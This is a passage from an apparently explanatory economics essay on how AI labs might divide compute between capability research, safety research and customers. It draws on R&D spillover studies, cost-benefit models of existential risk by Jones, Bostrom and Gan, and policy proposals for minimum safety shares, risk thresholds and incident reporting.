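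Another objection to the tax comparison is that a lab that releases a model sooner gains partly at its rivals' expense. If the lab earns $1 billion from the model and takes $600 million of that from competitors with nearly identical products, a delay costs the lab far more than it costs society.

Research can be crowded in the same way. Say four teams will split a $100 million reward equally if any of them finds a new training method, and together they have a 60 percent chance of finding it. A fifth team raises the chance to 65 percent. Its expected share is $13 million, but it adds only $5 million to the expected total. The remaining $8 million comes out of the other teams' expected shares. If the fifth team moved to safety work, its lab would give up an expected $13 million, while society would give up $5 million. Gans includes this effect in his model, where it draws too many scientists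 to the leading technology.

The strongest case against diverting compute starts with the benefits that AI research, like other kinds of invention, brings to people who didn't pay for it. A lab doesn't count these benefits when it decides how much research to do, so it may lose less than society does when compute is diverted.

#### Research that benefits other firms

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used data on American firms to measure how much a firm's research benefits other firms and how much it harms rivals. They relied on changes in federal and state tax incentives to see what happened when some firms had a reason to do more research. The benefits were much larger than the harm, and research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

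Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015. They used patents to find firms with similar technology, and sales data to find firms that competed for the same customers. A company's market value rose when firms with similar technology did more research and fell when its competitors did. They estimated that the last dollar spent on research earned a return of 13.6 percent for the firm and 57.7 percent for society, about four times as much.

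These estimates considerably weaken the argument about rivals. Firms gain from research partly by taking business from competitors, but for the average firm in the data, this was smaller than what others gained. The size of the benefit to others is less certain. When Lucking and colleagues used tax incentives to isolate the causal effect of research, the link between a company's value and research by firms with similar technology shrank by two thirds, while the effect on productivity stayed about the same.

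William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the postwar economy captured only about 2.2 percent of the total value their innovations created, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. They captured about 7 percent at first, but their share shrank over time.

If a research delay costs a lab $100 million in profits, society would lose about $420 million by the ratio from Lucking and colleagues, or about $4.5 billion by Nordhaus's share. Neither estimate comes from frontier AI, and both apply poorly to a short delay, since people still get the innovation later. But if similar ratios hold for AI, a lab's accounts leave out most of society's loss.

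Frontier labs may benefit others more than the average firm does. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms produce lower returns for society because they tend to work in technological niches. Frontier labs are large and work on very similar problems, so one lab's discovery is useful to the others. But the same spread of knowledge can make dangerous capabilities more common.

#### Two corrections at once

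When research both helps and harms outsiders, a charge based only on the harm can be a mistake. For example, a project might be worth $10 million to a lab and $30 million to other people.

| Expected harm to others | Value to society | Lab's decision if charged for the harm | Lab's decision if also paid for the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | +$20 million | cancels the project | goes ahead |
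| $50 million | −$10 million | cancels the project | cancels the project |

When the harm is $20 million, charging the lab for it stops a project that society should want. The government can avoid this by also paying the lab for the benefit to others, which is the reasoning behind tax incentives for research. But it would then have to estimate the benefit as well as the harm, and lobbyists would try to influence both estimates.

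Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* describes the main concern of innovation policy as markets failing to provide the right incentives for the rate and direction of research. An economy may do too little research overall and still too much of the kind that makes AI more dangerous.

Safety research also benefits people who don't pay for it, perhaps more than capability research does, because a lab can sell a stronger model but can't charge everyone who benefits when it prevents a disaster. If a dollar of either kind of research helped outsiders equally, shifting money between them would not reduce those benefits. The evidence on research in general therefore shows that slowing all research would sacrifice large benefits, but not whether moving compute from capability research to safety would leave outsiders better or worse off.

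#### Safety spending that fails

Ineffective safety work provides none of these benefits. In the earlier example, if output fell by 2 percent and the chance of disaster stayed at 10 percent, expected output would drop from 0.90 to 0.882. If the measures might lower the risk to 7 percent but might also leave it at 10 percent, they would need at least a 61 percent chance of success to be worth the lost output.

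A lab can easily spend money on measures that fall below that standard. It may choose safety projects because they look good in a report or also improve its products. A rule that requires a fixed compute share can make this worse, since a lab has to fill its quota even when its researchers have run out of good experiments. Even wasteful redistribution leaves some people with more money, whereas the resources used in a useless safety experiment are lost.

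A failed experiment can still show other researchers what not to try. A programme with a small chance of removing most of the danger may also be worth more than one that reliably removes a little. If the measures in the example could cut the risk from 10 to 1 percent, they would need only about a 20 percent chance of success.

#### Learning by releasing

Delay can also prevent people from finding out what is harmful. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Sam Altman argued that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn." *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) gives this view some support. If society learns about harm mainly through real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems appear sooner and people can respond.

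Whether this argument works depends on how people learn and whether they can undo the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast it with a model by Acemoglu and Lensman, in which knowledge about disasters arrives over time whether or not people use the technology, so waiting provides information without the danger. They also describe Gans's case for faster adoption as one in which society can reverse its decision. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, wider use will probably reveal the problem sooner, and the company can then withdraw it. But a company can't withdraw a model once someone has stolen its weights, and people couldn't learn from a disaster that destroyed everything.

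## How much safety spending is worth its cost, and who should pay for it

Covid-19 gives a rough idea of what people will give up to avoid a small chance of death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that Americans facing a risk of about 0.3 percent cut back so much activity that the economy lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones asks how much it would be worth spending to reduce it.

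American government agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 per person a year, or 5 to 6 percent of GDP, which is the most it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk entirely.

The calculation counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They prefer this argument to ones that rest on the value of all future generations, because those would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

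### Jones's model

In the model, people spend a share *s* of their income on safety for several years and then face a single risk of extinction. The best share satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

Here *δ* is the risk, *η* is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, *v* is about 180.

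In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The table shows how the best amount to spend changes with these inputs.

| Inputs | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
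| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was very small or safety work achieved little.

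These figures look too high for the inputs behind them. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs about $85,000. The first dollars achieve the most, but even they return only about 40 cents each, so on these inputs the best amount to spend would be zero.

The discrepancy seems to come from the units. The equations measure the value of a life in years of consumption but treat ten years of spending as one unit, so the cost appears ten times too small. If both are counted in years, each spending level in the table requires a starting risk ten times as high. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP is then right for a 10 percent risk, and 8.3 percent is right for a 5 percent risk. If the risk is below about 2.4 percent, no spending is worth its cost.

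Jones's broader conclusion can still hold after this correction. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. If those estimates apply to the coming decade and his assumptions about what money can achieve are right, it is still worth spending several percent of GDP to reduce the risk. If the risk is 1 percent, that much spending is justified only if safety work is more effective than he assumes or the calculation also counts future generations.

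#### A tax on chips

Jones ends by asking, without answering, whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that labs use to train and run AI, and fund safety research with the revenue. He raises the idea because the labs' decisions affect many people outside the labs.

The sums in Jones's model are far larger than anything labs spend now. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 300 times the annual cost of Anthropic's 6 percent share of research compute. A 10 percent tax on chips could pay for a large increase in safety research but not for his totals, because raising $290 billion a year would require buyers to spend $2.9 trillion a year on chips.

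Most taxes on compute lead labs to buy fewer chips. If researchers spent the proceeds on compute for safety work, much of that demand would return, and the tax would mainly shift chips from other uses to safety. It would then resemble a rule requiring labs to divert compute, except that people outside the labs would choose the projects.

Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes safety spending as money diverted from the AI race. Jones's equation leaves out the delay this could cause. It takes people's income as given, however fast AI develops, so they give up only consumption to pay for safety. If the money or chips come out of capability research, people also wait longer for better AI.

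### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the cost of later AI in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and the diseases that kill most of them. Bostrom considers only people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once then raises their life expectancy if

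$$(1-p) \times 1400 > 40$$

where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any *p* below 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends on people living very long lives and valuing distant years as much as near ones. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If people valued each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the limit would fall to about 44 percent, even with the 1,400 years. Few people would accept a plan that was certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, but the rule treats that plan the same as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies.

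Waiting is usually better than either launching now or never launching, because safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. With a life expectancy of 40 years, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year of waiting. Bostrom's assumptions imply that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{r + m_0}$$

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

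| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest waits come in between.

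The model's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high for short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. At that rate, if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, it would be worth waiting until the risk had fallen to about 6 percent, rather than the 19 percent implied by the model's rate.

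Small diversions of compute easily pass this test if they do even a little good. In Gan's model, moving 5 percent of a lab's total compute from capability research to safety delays the lab by about 0.6 months. If superintelligence were delayed by the same amount, each person would have about a 0.12 percent chance of dying in the meantime, using Bostrom's higher death rate. The safety work would have to lower the chance of disaster by about 0.12 percentage points to be worth the delay.

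Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the dangerous system to study. In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year before the system exists, by 70 percent a year for the first few months afterward, and by 25 percent a year for the year after that. If the risk started at 20 percent, the best pause before wide release would be about nine months. He therefore favours building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before wide release, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

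In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the analysis and says that a full judgement would have to include them. Including them would favour longer waits wherever waiting makes AI safer, because extinction would also prevent those generations from existing.

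### The one-third proposal

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. A third of OpenAI's 2025 research and development budget would have been about $6.3 billion. If five labs each spent that much on safety, the total would be about $32 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of American GDP.

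The proposal is therefore modest compared with Jones's figures but would be a large increase over what labs do now. If Anthropic raised safety from 6 percent of its research compute to a third, it would finish Gan's 18-month path about two months late. The real shift might be smaller, because the proposed budgets also include staff, and "ethical use" covers work that Anthropic's 6 percent leaves out.

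The right amount of safety work depends on the size of the risk and on how far additional work would reduce it, and neither has any particular connection to a lab's research budget. A rule that labs spend a fixed fraction of that budget on safety is easy to understand and to compare across labs, but a lab whose budget doubled would have to spend twice as much even if its models were no more dangerous.

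### Customers or capability research

Gan leaves the total amount of safety spending to a regulator and asks where the compute should come from. His lab starts from the split used earlier: 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The regulator wants to minimize the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. But no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose at most a fixed amount of service, which Gan calls the service budget.

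As before, danger comes both from each month spent at a given level of capability and from each new gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces the danger from both sources by the same proportion, and each additional fixed amount of knowledge halves the danger that remains.

In the main case, the service budget is 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Gan assumes this value grows with the square root of the compute serving customers. A lab can therefore cut customers' share of its compute from 45 to 35 percent and raise safety's share from 5 to 15 percent without exceeding the budget. The table shows what this achieves for different starting risks.

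| Use of compute | Risk starting at 75% | At 25% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to safety throughout | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 15% to safety throughout | 58% | 16% | 6.3% |
| Same service budget, with more safety early | 51% | 14% | 5.3% |

The starting risks are assumptions. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that risk to 40 percent. The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows if both assumptions are right, but it is not evidence for either.

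If these estimates are roughly right, the safety spending is well worth its cost. Over five years, customers lose only 0.37 percent of the services they would otherwise get. If a catastrophe would end those services, lowering its probability by less than half a percentage point would make up for the loss.

#### Why early spending achieves more

Early safety work protects against more of the danger. It also takes less away from customers, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with at that stage. Under a simple version of the early rule, the lab gives safety 26 percent of its compute until it is 30 percent of the way to the endpoint, then returns to 5 percent. This lowers the risk from 75 to 52 percent.

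Research speeds up so much in Gan's model that the lab needs about 12 of its 18 months to cover the first three tenths of capability development, and about 15 months to get halfway. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half, which the lab crosses in the last three months. Spending early under the best rule therefore means spending heavily on safety for about the first 12 months and stopping about three months before the most dangerous part begins.

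#### The value of finishing

Safety compute has the same direct effect whether it comes from customers or from capability research. But taking it from research also slows the lab down, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. The slowdown also prolongs exposure to the dangers of each level. In the baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so a unit of compute taken from research reduces danger by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

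The cost depends on what happens at the end of the 18 months, when the lab has an AI that outperforms top experts. Gan assumes that capability research then stops and frees its compute. If customers can use all of that compute, their share rises from 35 to 95 percent, and slowing research is expensive because it postpones this increase. If they can't use it, a delay only makes them wait longer for better models.

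| Source of the extra safety compute | Fall in danger per unit of compute | Service lost | Fall in danger per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.3 | 39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 4.1 | 66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if customers can use none of it | 4.1 | 37 | 0.111 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute for safety if customers can use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the finish. If customers can use more than that, the compute should come from them, and if they can use less, some should also come from capability research.

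The assumption that capability research stops is doubtful. A lab that has just built an AI better than top experts would probably go on to build a stronger one, unless a law or its own caution prevented it. Its researchers would then keep their half of the compute, so customers would gain little if the first AI were finished earlier. This is close to Gan's case in which customers can use none of the freed compute, so the compute for safety should come from capability research. But his model leaves out the danger of building the stronger AI.

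### What changes the answer

Several of Gan's other assumptions can determine the answer regardless of how much compute customers can use later. The table gives the values at which they do, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Condition | Better source |
|---|---|
| Capability research has more than 64% of total compute | research |
| Capability research has less than 42% | customers |
| Compute elasticity of research (*ε*) below 0.31 | research |
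| *ε* above 0.85 | customers |
| Service budget above 30% | research as well as customers |

The share of compute that goes to research matters because a lab with a lot of research compute loses less time when it gives some up. Gan puts Anthropic's share for the first half of 2026 at 73 percent or more, and concludes that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research rather than from customers, whose usage it already has to ration. But his figure includes compute used for other purposes, and the true research share may be below 64 percent.

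The rough estimates of *ε* from lab budgets range from 0.4 to 0.7, so they don't settle the question. The size of the service budget may matter more. As customers lose compute, each further unit they lose is more valuable to them. Once they are down to about 22 percent of the total, taking compute from research loses less value, even if customers could use all the compute that research would free. Small safety programmes can reasonably take their compute from serving customers, but very large ones should also take some from research.

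Gan's result is also very sensitive to how quickly extra service loses value. He cites estimates by Demirer and others that demand for tokens falls by slightly more than 1 percent when the price rises by 1 percent. Taken literally, these estimates imply that extra service loses value so fast that research should be worth funding in every case. But they are short-run estimates, and demand may respond more strongly once customers have had time to adjust.

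#### Who bears the cost in money

The same estimates suggest who would bear the financial cost, which Gan's model leaves out because it has no prices. If all labs cut service by 22 percent, as in his main case, and demand falls by 1.1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, prices would rise by about 25 percent. The labs' revenue would fall by only about 2 percent, so customers would bear nearly the whole cost.

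If only one lab cut service, it would lose more, because its customers could switch to a competitor instead of paying the higher price. If the compute came from capability research instead, today's customers would lose nothing at first. Shareholders would bear part of the loss because the lab's lead would shrink, and everyone who would have used the better models would wait longer for them.

#### Safety work that improves capability

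Capability spillover lowers the opportunity cost of safety research but doesn't necessarily change where the compute should come from. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. If the rise from 5 to 15 percent is drawn from compute that serves customers, the lab finishes about six days early instead of on time. Customers lose less service, so the regulator can fit more safety research within the same budget.

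A regulator who doesn't know about the spillover will choose too little safety work. In Gan's tests, this mistake raises the risk of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points at the main budget. Not knowing how productive safety research is adds almost no risk by comparison, because the best division of compute stays nearly the same. That result covers only the possibilities Gan tested, all of which assume that safety research achieves something.

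The spillover also speeds up development of the capability that makes AI dangerous. Gan includes this in his figures, and the extra knowledge still outweighs it in most of his cases. In a model with several labs, the gain could also spread to rivals who do less safety work.

### What safety compute buys

Every estimate so far depends on how much risk a unit of safety work removes, which is the least certain input. Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no compute of its own, since researchers also learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If that share doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the lab learns only about a fifth faster. If it rises from 5 to 18 percent, which is a third of research compute in his model, the lab learns 46 percent faster.

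The next table compares a 5 percent safety share with a 14.5 percent share, paid for by customers, under different assumptions about what safety research achieves.

| Assumption | Risk with 5% to safety | Risk with 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| One and a half times as productive | 51% | 31% |
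| Learning grows with the number of chips | 59% | 35% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, nearly tripling it barely changes the risk. If it is only a tenth as productive, the regulator should leave capability research alone, because the harm from extra months of exposure outweighs the benefit of what the lab learns in that time.

In the last row, safety learning depends on the number of chips as well as on safety's share, so it speeds up as the lab grows. This might be more accurate if AI systems do much of the safety research, since more chips would then mean more researchers as well as larger experiments. But the AI systems' results also need checking, and if people have to do that, their time could limit safety research however many chips it has.

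Researchers have measured only parts of this relationship. For example, Tice and colleagues made a small model choose harmful options far less often with very little extra compute, but nobody knows how much a better score on such a test lowers the risk of catastrophe. Gan writes that testing his model would require measuring how quickly particular kinds of safety work reduce the assessed danger. Counting the papers or evaluations a safety team produces would not be enough.

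In Gan's baseline, early safety spending is best because safety research is equally productive throughout the 18 months. His result could reverse only if that productivity more than tripled over the period. Bostrom expects a far larger jump in productivity, but only once the finished system exists, which is when Gan's period ends. If Bostrom is right, a lab should also reserve compute and time for that point, even if it has already spent heavily on safety.

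### Minimum shares for safety and customers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for pacing American AI companies. According to Gan's summary, the proposals would require labs to devote minimum shares of compute to customers and to transparent safety research. They would also limit which models labs can use for research and cap the monthly risk of catastrophe.

Minimum shares of compute for both customers and safety would come out of capability research, which gets whatever is left. Suppose a law reserved 50 percent of compute for customers and 10 percent for safety. Gan's lab would have to cut capability research from 50 to 40 percent, which would delay it by 1.3 months over the 18-month path. The lab could still earn money from the compute it moved to customers, so it would object less than if that compute had to stand idle. Customers would benefit if they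 could use the extra compute, as they probably could at a lab that is short of compute, such as Anthropic.

A minimum safety share is harder to enforce because legitimate safety research can also advance capability, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Requiring the work to be transparent would help, because outsiders could judge whether it was useful for safety. A lab might also have to publish methods that help its rivals, which would raise its own cost.

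The monthly ceiling serves the purpose of the rules more directly, since it limits danger instead of prescribing how much compute to use. But someone has to estimate the risk each month, and the estimates for a single path in this literature range from a few percent to 75 percent. A lab and a regulator could disagree about whether the same model was over the limit.

### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would have labs move resources only once automated AI research reaches a level likely to pose severe risks. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest that governments first define this level. If a lab passed it, the government would give the lab incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

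Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, and they worry that governments would regulate it badly. They think any policy should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should impose little burden if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. They also want it to avoid penalising careful labs or creating a regulator that a few companies could use to gain power. They support preparing now partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

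A threshold has a clearly lower opportunity cost than a minimum share, which takes compute from other uses every day whether or not the models are dangerous. A threshold requires almost nothing of a lab until the lab reaches it, so society gives up very little if the danger never appears. Moving resources into the use of existing AI also means customers can recover part of what they lose by waiting longer for better models.

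A late threshold would miss the best time for safety work. In Gan's model, the 18 months begin when AI can take over the coding in AI research, and a threshold at that point would sacrifice little. A threshold halfway to the endpoint would take effect with about three months left, when all the extra safety research under the best rule would already be finished.

A government also can't act on a threshold unless it knows when a lab has crossed it, and the labs hold most of the evidence. Fist and colleagues therefore want labs to publish more about how far they have automated their research. They support a legal duty to disclose how labs manage the risks, but oppose a legal duty to disclose the science behind AI progress. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require labs to report confidentially to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use of their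 models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
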